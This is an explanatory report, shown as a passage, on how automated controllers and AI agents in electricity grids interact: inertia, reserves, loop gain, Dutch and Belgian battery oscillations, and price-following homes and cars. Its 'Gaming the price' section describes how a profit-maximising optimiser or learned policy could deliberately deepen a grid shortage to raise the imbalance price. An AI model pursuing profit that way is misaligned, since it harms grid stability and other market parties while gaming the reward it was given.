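# Systemic risk from interacting AI agents in electricity grids

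## How a power grid stays in balance and what automated controllers do in it

An electricity grid carries power from generators to consumers and stores almost none of it, so power stations, solar panels and batteries have to match what homes, factories and data centres use every second. Large power stations used to do nearly all of this balancing, following instructions from a control room. Distributed energy resources now do a growing share of it. These are small generators, batteries and adjustable loads near consumers, such as rooftop solar panels and car chargers.

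Software runs most of this equipment. A controller is a device or program that measures something and responds without human approval. It may follow a fixed rule, solve an optimisation problem or use a learned policy, which is a way of choosing actions that comes from training on data. An AI agent is a controller that chooses its own actions to pursue a goal, using a learned policy or a language model.

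A power grid can go wrong even when every controller on it does exactly what its designer intended. A battery that discharges when power is short helps the grid, but thousands of batteries discharging at once can turn the shortage into a surplus, and if they then all charge to correct the surplus, the shortage comes back larger. This is a systemic risk, the risk that a whole system fails because of how its parts interact. Most of the recorded incidents involve fixed rules and other simple automation, so how much they reveal about AI agents has to be judged case by case.

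### Frequency and inertia

Grids run on alternating current, which completes 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. Rotating generators in power stations produce these cycles, and all the generators on one connected grid turn in step. When consumption exceeds generation, the generators lose some of their kinetic energy to cover the difference, so they slow down and the frequency falls. A surplus of generation speeds them up and raises the frequency.

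Frequency is therefore a continuous measure of balance that applies across the whole grid. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), the EU's main law on operating transmission grids, defines system frequency as one value for a whole connected area, with only minor differences between measuring points. The continental European area reaches from Portugal to Turkey, so a battery in Lisbon and a power station in Warsaw measure practically the same frequency.

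How fast the frequency moves depends on inertia, the resistance of the rotating machines to a change of speed. In its simplest form, the relation that engineers call the swing equation is:

df/dt = f₀ × ΔP / (2E)

Here df/dt is the change in frequency per second, f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is generation minus consumption, and E is the energy stored in all the rotating machines. The equation follows from conservation of energy, because the energy of a spinning mass grows with the square of its speed. Suppose the machines on a large 50 Hz grid store 1,200 gigawatt-seconds and a 3,000 MW source disconnects. The frequency falls by 50 × 3 / 2,400, or about 0.06 Hz each second. If nothing responded, it would be 0.2 Hz below normal after roughly three seconds. With half the stored energy, it would fall that far in half the time.

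That second case matters because solar panels and batteries add no rotating mass. They connect to an alternating-current grid through inverters, electronic devices that most modern wind turbines also use. As inverters displace conventional generators, E shrinks. Inverters can also react very quickly, and a grid-scale battery can go from idle to full output in about a second. So a grid with many inverters has less time to respond but can respond faster, and whether this helps or harms the grid depends on what the controllers do.

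### Voltage, reactive power and protection relays

Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current, varies from place to place. A grid can have voltage problems even when generation matches consumption and frequency is exactly right. Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, the part of the flow that swings back and forth between generators and the electric and magnetic fields around lines, transformers and motors, without doing useful work. Voltage sags where equipment supplies too little reactive power and rises where there is too much, as on long lines that carry little load. Reactive power is hard to send over long distances, so a region must solve most of its voltage problems with its own equipment. Operators and automatic devices adjust reactive power at generators, at the ends of lines and at transformers.

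A protection relay measures current, voltage or frequency and opens a circuit breaker when the reading crosses a set threshold, often within a fraction of a second. Some relays protect a single line or generator from damage. Others disconnect customers when the frequency drops too far, to protect the rest of the grid. This starts at 59.5 Hz in most of the United States and at 59.3 Hz in Texas. Each relay follows fixed rules and has no information about how many others are about to trip at the same threshold. Staying connected and working through a short disturbance, instead of tripping, is called ride-through.

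### The layers of reserves

System operators, such as TenneT in the Netherlands and PJM in the eastern United States, keep transmission grids balanced and secure. They buy reserves in layers. Inertia acts first and needs no controller, but it only slows the change in frequency, and the purchased reserves have to stop it.

Frequency containment reserve is the fastest of these. Elia, the Belgian transmission system operator, states in *Activation for balancing* that each participating asset must react within 2 seconds of a frequency deviation and deliver its full response, in proportion to the deviation, within 30 seconds. Each unit measures the frequency itself and applies a fixed rule, so it needs no message from a control room. In continental Europe, these reserves cover deviations of up to 0.2 Hz in either direction, according to the *System Defence Plan* (2022) from ENTSO-E, the association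 of European transmission system operators. With 3,000 MW of reserve spread evenly over that range, each 0.001 Hz of deviation activates 15 MW.

A proportional rule like this stops the fall but leaves the frequency slightly off target, because the reserve delivers only while there is a deviation. The next layer, automatic frequency restoration reserve, removes the remaining deviation. According to ENTSO-E's *Load Frequency Control Annual Report 2025* (2026), a computer in the control centre measures the area's error and sends out new instructions every 4 to 10 seconds. Providers in Belgium have five minutes to reach full output. Many European operators now share this reserve through a platform called PICASSO, which chooses the bids to activate by solving an optimisation every 4 seconds, or about 7.8 million times a year (ENTSO-E, 2025).

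Manual reserve comes last, when an operator requests it. It must arrive within 12.5 minutes on the shared European platform, according to ENTSO-E's *FAQ from Stakeholder Workshops*, and within 15 minutes in Germany, according to *Balancing services* from the Bundesnetzagentur, the national regulator.

These layers of control usually keep the frequency close to 50 Hz. ENTSO-E found that the continental European grid was more than 0.05 Hz away from 50 Hz for 13,922 minutes in 2025, which is under 3% of the year and within the legal target of 15,000 minutes. The grid missed that target in 2023. Once the deviation reaches 0.2 Hz, the containment reserve is fully used. Beyond that, automatic defence plans take over, and these can go as far as deliberately disconnecting customers.

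### Planning for failures

A fault can spread faster than a person can react, so operators prepare for it beforehand. Their basic rule is the N-1 criterion: a grid must survive the loss of any single major component, such as a line, a transformer or a generator, without breaching its security limits. The European Commission has a separate term, "exceptional contingency", for several failures at once from a common cause. (Such a common-cause failure defeats the usual reassurance that two independent breakdowns rarely coincide.)

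The reference incident is the largest sudden loss or surplus of power that a grid's fastest reserves are sized to cover. In continental Europe it is 3,000 MW, and for years the operators bought that amount of containment reserve. Under the method in ENTSO-E's *All Continental Europe TSOs’ proposal for assumptions and methodology* (2025), they start by simulating the grid with 3,000 MW of reserve, taking account of patterns in load, generation and inertia, and add 100 MW at a time until they expect a shortfall no more than once in 20 years. They added this method to their joint rulebook, ENTSO-E's *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves* (2019), in December 2025.

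A sudden demand from about 270,000 car chargers of 11 kW each would use up the reserves held for a 3,000 MW loss, just as the loss of two or three large power stations would. But planners apply the N-1 criterion to a list of components, which includes a group of chargers with the same software setting only if someone has added it.

When planning fails, the usual result is a cascading failure, in which each outage makes further outages more likely. When a line trips, its power shifts to neighbouring lines, and if one of those overloads, its relay disconnects it too. Each relay correctly protects its own equipment, but their combined disconnections produce the cascade.

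### Who controls what, and with what kind of software

Five groups make most of the decisions that matter here.

| Who or what | Measures | Acts on | Usual kind of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home energy system | Household use, solar output, retail price | Car charger, heating, home battery | Fixed rule or a small optimisation |
| Aggregator | State of many devices, market prices, operator requests | A whole fleet of devices | Optimisation, often with learned forecasts |
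| Battery trader | Market and imbalance prices | One or more large batteries | Fixed rule or optimisation, often with learned forecasts |
| Inverter | Voltage and frequency at its own terminals | One solar array, turbine or battery | Fixed rule with adjustable settings |
| Control room | The transmission grid | Reserves, generators, switches | People, with fixed-rule and optimising software |

An aggregator is a company that controls many distributed energy resources and sells their combined response. Together, these resources are called a virtual power plant. An aggregator can move as much power as a conventional power station, using equipment owned by thousands of people.

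Utility Dive (2026) reports that utilities already use deep learning for load and weather forecasts, demand response and the aggregation of distributed resources. But "deep learning in aggregation" can describe two different arrangements. In one, a learned model forecasts tomorrow's demand and an ordinary optimiser decides what each battery does. In the other, a learned policy makes that decision itself. Either arrangement can act on a wrong forecast, but a learned policy can also act in ways that nobody programmed, and only the second arrangement comes close to the definition of an AI agent.

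The best-documented use of language models in grid operation is in control rooms, where they advise human staff. The California Independent System Operator reviews hundreds of requests each day to take generators and lines out of service. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026) describes a set of language-model agents that now does part of this work in live operation. One agent reviews more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night and flags anomalies, another answers questions about procedures with citations, and a third monitors critical outages and raises alerts. Human reviewers keep the final authority. Khuhro is a senior vice president at OATI, the company that built and sells the system, so the performance figures deserve some caution. The system's advisory role has better support, because the operator's own staff described the same limit at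 the pilot stage. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* (Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan) said that the tool's suggestions would remain advisory.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, also presents machine learning as a source of real-time recommendations for its staff. Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory built GridMind, a language-model "co-pilot" for power system operators. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) shows an alarm-analysis tool from another US national laboratory that runs its model on local machines. The vendors and laboratories call many of these programs agents, but none of the programs, as described, operates a switch or dispatches a generator, so they are not controllers in the sense used here.

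The division of work between conventional controllers and AI agents could change. Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned utility, told reporters in September 2026 that it will use agentic AI to "execute multi-step processes autonomously", but declined to say which processes, according to Utility Dive. Less directly involved in running the grid, the start-up Emerald AI sells software that turns a utility's request for less demand into power targets for a data centre's computing, cooling and batteries, within limits both parties agree in advance.

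Nobody can say with much precision how widely AI is used in electricity grids. New York's Public Service Commission opened an inquiry in September 2026 and ordered the state's utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses because the extent of those uses "remains unclear", Utility Dive reports. That inventory will probably miss much of what households, aggregators and battery traders run for themselves. In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (T&D stands for transmission and distribution), Stewart, Yockey and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory (2025) found no widespread regulation of AI in the electricity sector and expected adoption to outpace any that comes. They suggest that designs for high-consequence uses, such as autonomous protection, may need a fallback and a manual mode.

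### Loop gain: how correct responses add up to an oscillation

The loop gain is the number of megawatts of response that one megawatt of error causes. It matters more than the intelligence of any single controller, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose a grid has a steady shortage of 200 MW. A group of controllers responds to it, but one step late: at each step they supply k times the shortage they saw at the step before, or absorb k times the surplus. Writing shortages as negative numbers, the rule is:

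next imbalance = −200 − k × last imbalance

With k = 0.5, the controllers measure an imbalance of −200 MW and supply 100 MW, which leaves −100 MW. They respond to this smaller imbalance by cutting their supply to 50 MW, so the imbalance grows to −150 MW. It then moves to −125 MW and eventually settles near −133 MW. This smaller shortage is the same kind of offset that containment reserve leaves for the slower layers to remove.

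With k = 1.5, the controllers measure an imbalance of −200 MW and supply 300 MW. This overshoot, a correction larger than the error, creates a surplus of 100 MW. The controllers then switch to absorbing 150 MW, but the original 200 MW shortage remains, so the imbalance drops to −350 MW. The sequence runs −200, +100, −350, +325, with each swing larger than the last. Each step multiplies the distance from the resting point by k and flips its sign, so the swings die out when k is below one and grow when it is above one.

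Strong responses are dangerous when they are delayed. If the same controllers could respond instantly, a gain of 1.5 would leave a steady shortage of 80 MW, smaller than the 133 MW shortage left by the group with the lower gain.

Suppose the response is split among batteries with separate owners, and each battery supplies 2% of the last shortage it measured, or 4 MW for a shortage of 200 MW. Twenty-five such batteries have a combined gain of 0.5, and the grid is stable, but seventy-five have a gain of 1.5, which makes it unstable. Each battery follows the same rule in both cases, so an engineer who tested one would find nothing wrong with it. The gain depends on how many batteries respond, so an owner who knows only about their own can't calculate it.

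Real grids are in some respects less prone to these swings than the example. Batteries have a maximum output, which limits the size of the swings, and many controllers smooth their measurements or change output gradually. But in the example, a shared signal and a delay are enough to cause the swings, without any learning, communication between batteries or bad intent.

### Three ways in which controllers become coupled

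Controllers can affect one another through the physical grid. Every inverter and relay that measures frequency also influences the frequency that the others measure, and neighbouring devices affect one another through their shared local voltage. Operators have long experience with this coupling. They test the units that provide reserves and decide how much response each area must hold.

A price links controllers that may be hundreds of kilometres apart and have no technical connection. If the price falls at a known time, every optimiser that minimises cost will tend to shift its demand to that time. A mild version of this already happens when power stations start and stop on the hour because the market divides time that way, which ENTSO-E names as a cause of frequency deviations.

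Shared design is harder to see from outside. Devices with the same factory setting, supplier or forecasting model tend to respond the same way to the same conditions, even if they don't communicate. Stewart and colleagues note that smaller utilities tend to buy AI tools rather than build them, and often lack the bargaining power to have a product adjusted, which favours uniformity. Shared forecasts can have the same effect. Santee Cooper's finance chief told reporters that a one-degree error in the temperature forecast can shift the utility's power needs by about 100 MW. One utility can buy extra power to cover a shortfall, but if its neighbours used the same weather model, they could all be short in the same hour.

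A correlated response occurs when many controllers act alike at the same time because they share a signal, a setting, a supplier or a model. Grid planning has not always allowed for this. ENTSO-E's rulebook for grid operators bases each control area's error targets on the assumption that errors in different areas are uncorrelated. The rulebook describes this as a simplification, and it applies to quality targets rather than the size of the fastest reserves. A common price or widely sold software could make the assumption false.

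These couplings appear on real grids in the behaviour of batteries in the Netherlands and Belgium, homes and cars that respond to prices, solar inverters, and data centres in Virginia, and in the Iberian blackout of April 2025. Experiments with learning controllers and a published scenario of AI agents that trade with one another raise further questions about what cascade models can predict and what the rules require.

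## Dutch and Belgian batteries that overcorrect the grid's imbalance

The Netherlands and Belgium pay companies that help correct the grid's imbalance on their own initiative. This keeps balancing cheap, but in 2024 the responses in the Netherlands became so large and fast that they turned shortages into surpluses, or the reverse, within minutes. Batteries, solar farms and wind farms all contributed to this real-world case of the loop-gain problem.

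### How the imbalance price rewards a deviation

Anyone who feeds power into these grids or takes it out does so through a balance responsible party, a company that pays for departures from its planned position. The system operator settles the net departure over each quarter-hour. A party can therefore fall behind in the first five minutes and catch up in the next ten without paying anything, as TenneT's *Balancing markets* explains.

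The settlement uses the imbalance price, which is based on the cost of the reserves that the operator called on. In the Netherlands, it normally equals the price of the most expensive reserve bid that TenneT activated in that quarter-hour. Suppose the Dutch grid is short of power, the imbalance price is €200 per MWh, and a battery owner delivers 10 MW more than planned for the whole quarter-hour. TenneT pays the owner €500 for the extra 2.5 MWh. A party that was 10 MW short pays TenneT the same amount.

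Battery owners therefore have a reason to depart from their schedules in whichever direction helps the grid, a practice called implicit, passive or smart balancing. The price rewards this whether or not the grid operator wants it. *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information* (Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb, 2026), a report for the Swedish research body Energiforsk, found that market parties respond to imbalance prices even in countries that prohibit doing so.

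TenneT and its Belgian counterpart Elia encourage the practice and publish the data that make it possible. Every minute, TenneT's *Balance delta* page shows a new snapshot of the reserve power in use and its price. Until late 2024, these figures appeared about two minutes after the event. Elia publishes a provisional imbalance price every minute, also with a delay of about two minutes, according to Bruninx, Decuyper and colleagues (2026) in *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models*. Tolstrup and colleagues point out that EU law gives operators half an hour to publish the state of the system.

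The operators have good reasons to share a lot of data. Batteries and solar farms outside the reserve market can use it to help correct imbalances, often at a lower cost than the reserves. TenneT activates reserves only once an imbalance exists, so it needs to buy less when market parties remove most of the imbalance themselves.

### The Dutch oscillations

In November 2024 TenneT reported that market parties were responding so strongly and quickly to the published data that the reserves it activated kept swinging by up to 1 GW. It wrote in a market notice that the oscillations "pose a risk to the system stability of the entire continent" (quoted in Lips and Lens, 2025, *Insights from Game Theory into the Impact of Smart Balancing*).

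The fullest public evidence is in *Codewijzigingsvoorstel beperking regelsnelheid passief meeregelen*, a proposal that Netbeheer Nederland, the association of Dutch grid operators, sent to the national regulator in March 2025. One of its charts shows the national imbalance swinging with an amplitude of 1 GW between eight and ten in the morning. The meter readings below it show four large sites switching on and off very quickly during the same two hours. The grid operators thought the weather was an unlikely cause because the sites switched simultaneously.

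They also measured how far the imbalance in each minute was from its quarter-hour average. The typical difference grew from about 40 MW in November and December 2023 to about 60 MW in July and August 2024. Part of this 50% increase may be seasonal, because there is much more solar power to switch off in summer than in winter.

The swings occur mostly when the grid has a surplus and the price for reducing output is low. If that price is negative, every megawatt-hour of unplanned output costs its producer money, so solar farms shut down and batteries charge. Both can respond within seconds, but TenneT's automatic reserve needs up to five minutes to reach full output, so it is still absorbing power after they have turned the surplus into a shortage. The price then jumps, the solar farms and batteries reverse, and the reserve is again moving in the wrong direction.

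Nobody has publicly established what kind of software drove these responses. Energie-Nederland and Energy Storage NL, which represent energy companies and storage firms, told the grid operators that it was unclear who was contributing to the oscillations. Lips and Lens describe the parties' control methods as unknown. The controllers could have been using learned price forecasts, but a rule as simple as "charge when the price is below zero" would be enough to produce such responses.

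A swing of 1 GW equals a third of the reference incident for continental Europe and could move the frequency of the whole area by almost 0.07 Hz until slower reserves compensated. In practice, the rest of the continent absorbed the swings, and Netbeheer Nederland reports that balancing quality fell but supply was not interrupted. But other European operators repeatedly complained to TenneT, which feared that an extreme case could put the grid into an emergency state.

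### What TenneT tried

TenneT first changed the timing of its data, temporarily raising the publication delay from two minutes to five on 3 December 2024. It wanted to make the result of a response less certain, so that fewer parties would respond. In February 2025 it told a meeting of grid users that the oscillations had shrunk somewhat but were still outside the range it could manage well.

TenneT's more ambitious plan, proposed in March 2025, was to limit how fast units responding to the published data could change their output. The limit was 20% of a unit's capacity per minute, or 100 MW per minute for units larger than 500 MW. At 20% per minute, a unit needs five minutes to go from zero to full output, which is also the time TenneT allows its automatic reserve. The market would therefore no longer respond faster than the reserve.

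TenneT had already asked for this restraint several times. Some parties said they would not comply until the rule was in the grid code, because their competitors might not comply. A battery owner who slows down alone loses income and barely reduces the swings.

The industry associations raised two reasonable objections to the limit. First, they expected the oscillations to return as more solar, wind and storage came online, even if every unit complied. The limit applied to each unit, so the total ramp it allowed would grow with capacity. At 20% per minute, 2,000 MW of capacity could ramp by 400 MW per minute, and 8,000 MW could ramp by 1,600 MW. Second, they doubted that anyone could enforce the limit, since it applied only to responses to the published data. A company that ramped faster could say that it was balancing its own portfolio, which the proposal allowed.

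The grid operators withdrew the proposed ramp limit in January 2026 because the regulator could not see how they would check that a unit was reacting to the data, according to Netbeheer Nederland's *Intrekken codewijzigingsvoorstel operationele maximale regelsnelheid* (2026). They promised a broader version for later in 2026. Lips and Lens list the ramp limit among the measures that TenneT took, but this proposal never became a binding rule.

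TenneT also raised the amount of restoration reserve it plans for and made that market easier to enter. For example, it introduced contracts for four-hour blocks, which suit batteries and solar farms that cannot promise a full day. This matters for the oscillations because a battery in the reserve market follows TenneT's instructions, so TenneT decides how many megawatts respond in total. Whether owners switch depends on which market pays more. The industry associations said in early 2025 that reserve contracts could pay less than trading on the imbalance price. Wampack, in *aFRR pays better than passive imbalance. Here's how you can get started*, reports that the reserve market paid more for a simulated solar farm between July 2025 and June 2026, with up to 69% more profit from the output it gave up. Her employer sells equipment for joining the reserve market, and the simulation covers a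 single installation.

The redesign of the reserve controller is meant to reduce TenneT's own contribution to the loop. Reserve that TenneT requests during a shortage can arrive during the surplus that follows and increase it. TenneT therefore planned to activate less reserve when the imbalance is swinging strongly. The drawback is a weaker response if one of those swings turns out to be a lasting shortage.

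Dual pricing predates the oscillations. The Dutch rules normally apply one price to everyone, but they apply two when TenneT has had to activate reserves in both directions within a quarter-hour, a condition called regulation state 2. If the upward price is €300 and the downward price is −€50, a party that was short pays €300 per MWh, and a party that delivered too much pays €50 per MWh. At these prices, a party loses money on any deviation, even one that helped the grid when it began.

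This should discourage overshoot, but a battery owner finds out only afterwards whether the quarter-hour had two prices. On extreme days in 2024, about 75% of quarter-hours did. The share was 17% over the whole year and rose to 27% in 2025, according to figures from TenneT's annual market update cited by Wampack. TenneT attributed the increase partly to fast equipment responding to the same price and partly to closer coupling with PICASSO, the European reserve platform, which can also reverse the direction of activation. Two years of penalties and delays had not made such reversals rare, although the figures don't show that the oscillations themselves grew.

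TenneT considered publishing no imbalance data and publishing it in real time, but rejected both options. Without published data, it would have to correct the imbalance alone and buy much more reserve. It conceded that real-time data would let parties see the imbalance shrinking and reduce their response, but the data would also let them see when they could profit from creating an imbalance.

### Does a longer delay help?

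A simple calculation suggests that slower data should make matters worse. In the earlier loop-gain example, the controllers jumped straight to their new output, and the swings grew once the gain passed one. If the controllers move gradually, the limit is higher. Let d be the age of the data in minutes and τ the time a controller takes to cover about 63% of the distance to its target. The limit is

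k = √(1 + ω²τ²), where ω is the smallest positive solution of ωd + arctan(ωτ) = π

With τ at five minutes and data two minutes old, the swings grow once the gain exceeds about 4.6. With data five minutes old, that threshold falls to 2.3, so the longer delay would have to drive away half of the responding capacity to keep the grid as stable as before. The same formula supports TenneT's speed limit, because with τ at one minute and data two minutes old, the threshold is only 1.5.

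Lips and Lens, of the University of Stuttgart, reach a similar conclusion about the delay using a different method. They model two market parties, each with 150 MW of fast equipment, that choose whether to respond when a power station fails and leaves a shortage of 200 MW. If one party responds, the shortage shrinks to 50 MW and that party gains g. If both respond, they create a surplus of 100 MW and each loses l. A party that doesn't respond earns nothing.

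| | B stays out | B responds |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays out** | 0, 0 | 0, g |
| **A responds** | g, 0 | −l, −l |

(The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.)

The best outcome for the grid is for exactly one of the two parties to respond. This outcome is also stable, because neither party can do better by changing only its own choice. But either party could be the one that responds, and identical parties that cannot communicate have no way to choose which.

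They can also choose at random. If B responds with probability p, A can expect (1 − p)g − pl from responding, against nothing from staying out. A is indifferent when the two are equal, which gives

p = g / (g + l)

By symmetry the same holds for B, so this is an equilibrium too. Lips and Lens calculated g and l by simulating the reserves and prices over two quarter-hours. With German pricing, a decision ten minutes into the quarter-hour and equipment that stays within the 20% speed limit, g is 0.27 and l is 0.11 on their scale. Each party then responds with a probability of 0.71. In about half of all games (0.71 × 0.71), both respond and together they overcorrect the imbalance. On average, each party does only as well as it would by staying out, so its average profit is zero.

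The timing of the decision makes a large difference. These results are for equipment at the 20% limit:

| Pricing | Time of decision | Probability that each responds | Both respond | Both respond, average of learning runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 1 minute | 0.44 | 19% | 15.4% |
| Dutch | 5 minutes | 0.53 | 28% | 17.6% |
| Dutch | 10 minutes | 0.71 | 50% | 23.1% |
| German | 1 minute | 0.47 | 22% | 17.5% |
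| German | 5 minutes | 0.67 | 45% | 23.9% |
| German | 10 minutes | 0.71 | 50% | 25.5% |

Parties probably overshoot because imbalances are settled per quarter-hour. By the tenth minute, the original shortage has already strongly influenced the price, so an overshoot in the last five minutes costs them little. Overreactions become more likely if older data lead parties to decide later, which is why Lips and Lens call the longer data delay counterproductive.

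However, their game leaves out the deterrent effect that TenneT was counting on, because it assumes that both parties know g and l when they decide. TenneT delayed the data to make the payoff uncertain. A delay can deter some parties and also make those that remain more dangerous. The modest improvement in the winter of 2024–25 suggests that deterrence was the stronger effect at first, but one winter is weak evidence, especially with other measures under way. Delaying the data is a poor long-term remedy in any case, because a company that can forecast the imbalance well needs TenneT's data less.

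### Whether the risk is inherent

Real traders don't solve for an equilibrium, so Lips and Lens also simulated parties that learn from experience. Each party keeps one score for responding and another for staying out. It updates these scores based on the payoffs it received and, to a varying degree, those it would have received from the other choice. In most versions, older results gradually lose weight. The researchers tried 54 combinations of learning settings, each with 100 random starting points.

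In the runs shown in detail, one party ends up responding almost always and the other seldom. They still occasionally respond at the same time, but neither changes its behaviour because responding is profitable enough on average. Across all the scenarios, the average rate of overreaction was between 14% and 26%, and it exceeded 50% for some settings.

Lips and Lens's results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that the risk is inherent in implicit balancing, however an operator implements it. The averages of 14% to 26% come from simulated parties that keep some randomness in their choices. When the parties always picked the option with the higher score, overreactions occurred in at most 0.5% of games on average. Lips and Lens argue, reasonably, that some randomness is realistic for both people and machine learning, but then much of the risk comes from that randomness rather than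 from the market.

The overshoot also depends on the options in the game, where a party can respond only with its full 150 MW or not at all. If each could offer 100 MW, both could respond and the shortage would disappear exactly. Lips and Lens expect most of their findings to hold with more players and more options, but they haven't tested this. The game does show that two sensible parties with accurate information can overshoot regularly and have no reason to stop.

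They recommend telling parties about likely payoffs as early as possible and giving them a channel for arranging to take turns. Taking turns would solve the problem in the game, but in a real market, competitors who agree on who responds to a shortage could use the same channel to agree on a price.

### Batteries in a simulated Belgian market

Bruninx and colleagues, at two Belgian universities, simulated many batteries at once and let the batteries' behaviour affect the price. Their simulator replays Belgium's 2023 imbalance minute by minute. At each step it selects the cheapest reserves that cover the imbalance, calculates the provisional price and sends it to the batteries after a delay. The batteries' response changes the imbalance, which changes the reserves and the price at the next step.

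Each battery discharges at full power if the latest price is above an upper threshold, charges at full power if it is below a lower one, and otherwise does nothing. The researchers optimised the thresholds on 2022 prices, producing cautious, medium and risk-neutral versions of this rule. The rule stays fixed during the simulation, uses no price forecasts and ignores the battery's own effect on the market.

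In the simulation, 200 MW of these batteries made large imbalances rarer and cut balancing costs by about 12.5%. Above 200 MW, overshoots forced the operator to activate more reserves and costs rose, until from 450 MW they were higher than with no simulated batteries. These capacities come on top of whatever was already responding to prices in 2023, so they don't give a safe total for Belgium. The simulator also leaves out reserve sharing with neighbouring countries, which Belgium had not yet joined in 2023 and which would change the costs.

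As more batteries joined, the imbalances measured each minute grew clearly larger, but those measured over 15 minutes hardly changed because the swings mostly cancelled out. For example, suppose the grid is 250 MW short for half of a quarter-hour and has a surplus of 150 MW for the other half. The operator has to deal with both, but the settlement shows only the average, a shortage of 50 MW.

This is also why the batteries remain profitable. A battery that discharged for most of that quarter-hour earns the shortage price, because it delivered extra energy in a period that counts as a shortage. The operator activated reserves to absorb the surplus, and the settlement does not fully recover their cost from those who caused it. In the simulation, profit per megawatt fell steeply up to about 200 MW of batteries and more slowly after that. It was still positive above 450 MW, where the batteries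 together were making balancing more expensive. Investors would therefore have a reason to keep building batteries past the point where the grid benefits.

A better price formula helps only a little. Under the current Belgian formula, a small amount of an expensive manual reserve bid can set the price for everyone. Elia has proposed two alternatives. One, a weighted average of the reserve prices, gives less extreme results and produced the lowest costs from 300 MW upwards. But under all three formulas, costs fell at first and then rose.

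### Controllers that allow for their own effect

Bruninx and colleagues suggest that operators should encourage controllers that account for how they affect the market and how other parties react. They did not simulate this. Other researchers have developed such controllers, some of them with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, but Bruninx and colleagues say that work focuses on one market participant at a time. Whether the remedy still works when everyone adopts it depends on what each controller assumes about the others.

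In a simple example, the grid is short 200 MW, the price is proportional to the remaining shortage, and charging a battery costs nothing. A controller that correctly accounts for its own effect on the price but ignores other controllers will supply 100 MW, because that maximizes price times volume. Two such controllers remove the shortage exactly, three create a surplus of 100 MW, and ten create a surplus of 800 MW.

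If the controllers all predict one another correctly, they never overshoot, however many there are. With n controllers, each supplies 200 / (n + 1) MW. Ten controllers therefore supply about 18 MW each and 182 MW together, which leaves a small shortage.

Reaching that equilibrium is difficult. If each of n controllers assumes that the others will repeat their last response, and chooses its own best reply, the distance from the equilibrium is multiplied by −(n − 1)/2 in every round. With two controllers the distance shrinks, and with three it stays the same size. With five it doubles and changes direction each round, until the batteries reach their maximum output. The loop gain is again above one, even though these controllers optimise and take account of their rivals. Making each controller more intelligent helps only if it can also estimate well what all the others are about to do.

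The operator can make that estimate better because it sees the total response. It could publish the price it expects after the batteries have reacted, instead of the price for the present shortage. This works if the batteries have different thresholds, because about 200 MW of them will then respond at some price. With 500 MW of identical batteries, no such price exists. A price above their shared threshold brings in all 500 MW and creates a surplus, which makes the published price wrong. A price below it brings in none, so the shortage remains. The operator would have to limit the response another way, for instance by sending the batteries different signals.

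### Gaming the price

Any controller that can predict its effect on the price can also earn more by making the imbalance worse. In the Netherlands, the most expensive activated bid normally sets the price for the whole quarter-hour. During a shortage, a 100 MW battery that discharges for 15 minutes delivers 25 MWh and, at €200 per MWh, earns €5,000. If it instead charges for the first three minutes, the shortage deepens and TenneT has to activate a bid at €500 per MWh. The battery then discharges for the remaining twelve minutes, delivering only 15 MWh on balance but earning €7,500.

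An optimiser or a learned policy could arrive at this strategy without anyone intending manipulation, if it was built only to maximise profit and modelled the price well enough. TenneT cited the risk of manipulation as its reason for refusing to publish the imbalance in real time, but did not report any actual case. Karimi Madahi and colleagues studied gaming strategies in European imbalance settlement, and Bruninx and colleagues based their simulator partly on that study.

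Dutch grid operators have since moved to close a related loophole. Netbeheer Nederland's *Codewijzigingsvoorstel publicatietijdstip biedprijsladders balanceringsenergie* (2026) proposes publishing the list of reserve bids for a quarter-hour only once those bids are final, so that nobody can use it to adjust a bid.

### Home batteries in the same market

Households entered this market through aggregators. *aFRR Bidding Strategies for Home Battery Aggregators*, a Delft University of Technology study, describes implicit balancing as the business model of companies such as Zonneplan, a Dutch energy supplier that controls its customers' batteries. The study links the sudden, widespread use of this strategy to the oscillations and the frequent quarter-hours with two prices, which made the strategy less profitable. It does not separate the share of home batteries from that of solar farms and large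 batteries, so how much home batteries contributed to the 2024 swings remains unknown.

A fleet of home batteries is much harder to observe than a power station, partly because each battery shares its grid connection with everything else in the house. A hundred thousand batteries of 5 kW add up to 500 MW, and one company's software may send all of them the same instruction in the same minute. The withdrawn speed limit had no minimum size, so it would have covered home batteries, but the industry associations had already warned that TenneT could not easily monitor some of the parties that respond.

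These batteries also strain local grids, because the imbalance price is the same across the whole country and doesn't reflect the limits of each street's cables and transformers. Eighty home batteries charging at 5 kW each draw 400 kW, enough to fully load a small neighbourhood transformer even without other household demand. CE Delft's *LS-netcongestie door kortetermijnmarktprikkels* (2025) examines this risk of congestion on low-voltage grids, where a response that is useful nationally can raise the local peak. Nguyen, Van Der Holst and colleagues (2025), in *A congestion-dependent imbalance pricing mechanism for regions allowing passive balancing*, propose an imbalance price that also depends on congestion, which would give owners of batteries behind a crowded transformer less reason to charge them at the same time as the rest of the country.

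## Homes and electric cars that follow the same price

The Dutch and Belgian batteries respond to a price that changes every minute. Most homes with a flexible tariff follow prices that change less often, either spot prices that an auction sets the day before or a night rate that starts at the same time every evening. Owners know hours ahead when power will be cheap, and many of their devices start as soon as the cheap period begins.

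Following the price can be the right choice for each device's owner. Suppose electricity costs €0.30 per kWh until midnight and €0.10 afterwards. A driver who needs 14 kWh saves €2.80 by waiting, and a single 7 kW charger is far too small to change the price. A timer and a small optimisation program would both start charging at midnight because they use the same prices. Customers who schedule their use by hand get similar advice. *Do you use exchange electricity?*, from the Finnish network company Caruna, suggests concentrating electric heating in the cheapest hours of the night, generally between one and five.

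### Half a million cars at midnight

Suppose 500,000 drivers come home over four hours, plug in on arrival and charge for two hours at 7 kW. Demand grows by about 15 MW a minute and levels off at 1,750 MW, because no more than half the cars charge at the same time. If all the drivers instead wait for a cheaper price at midnight, demand jumps by 3,500 MW, twice the earlier peak, because every car starts charging together.

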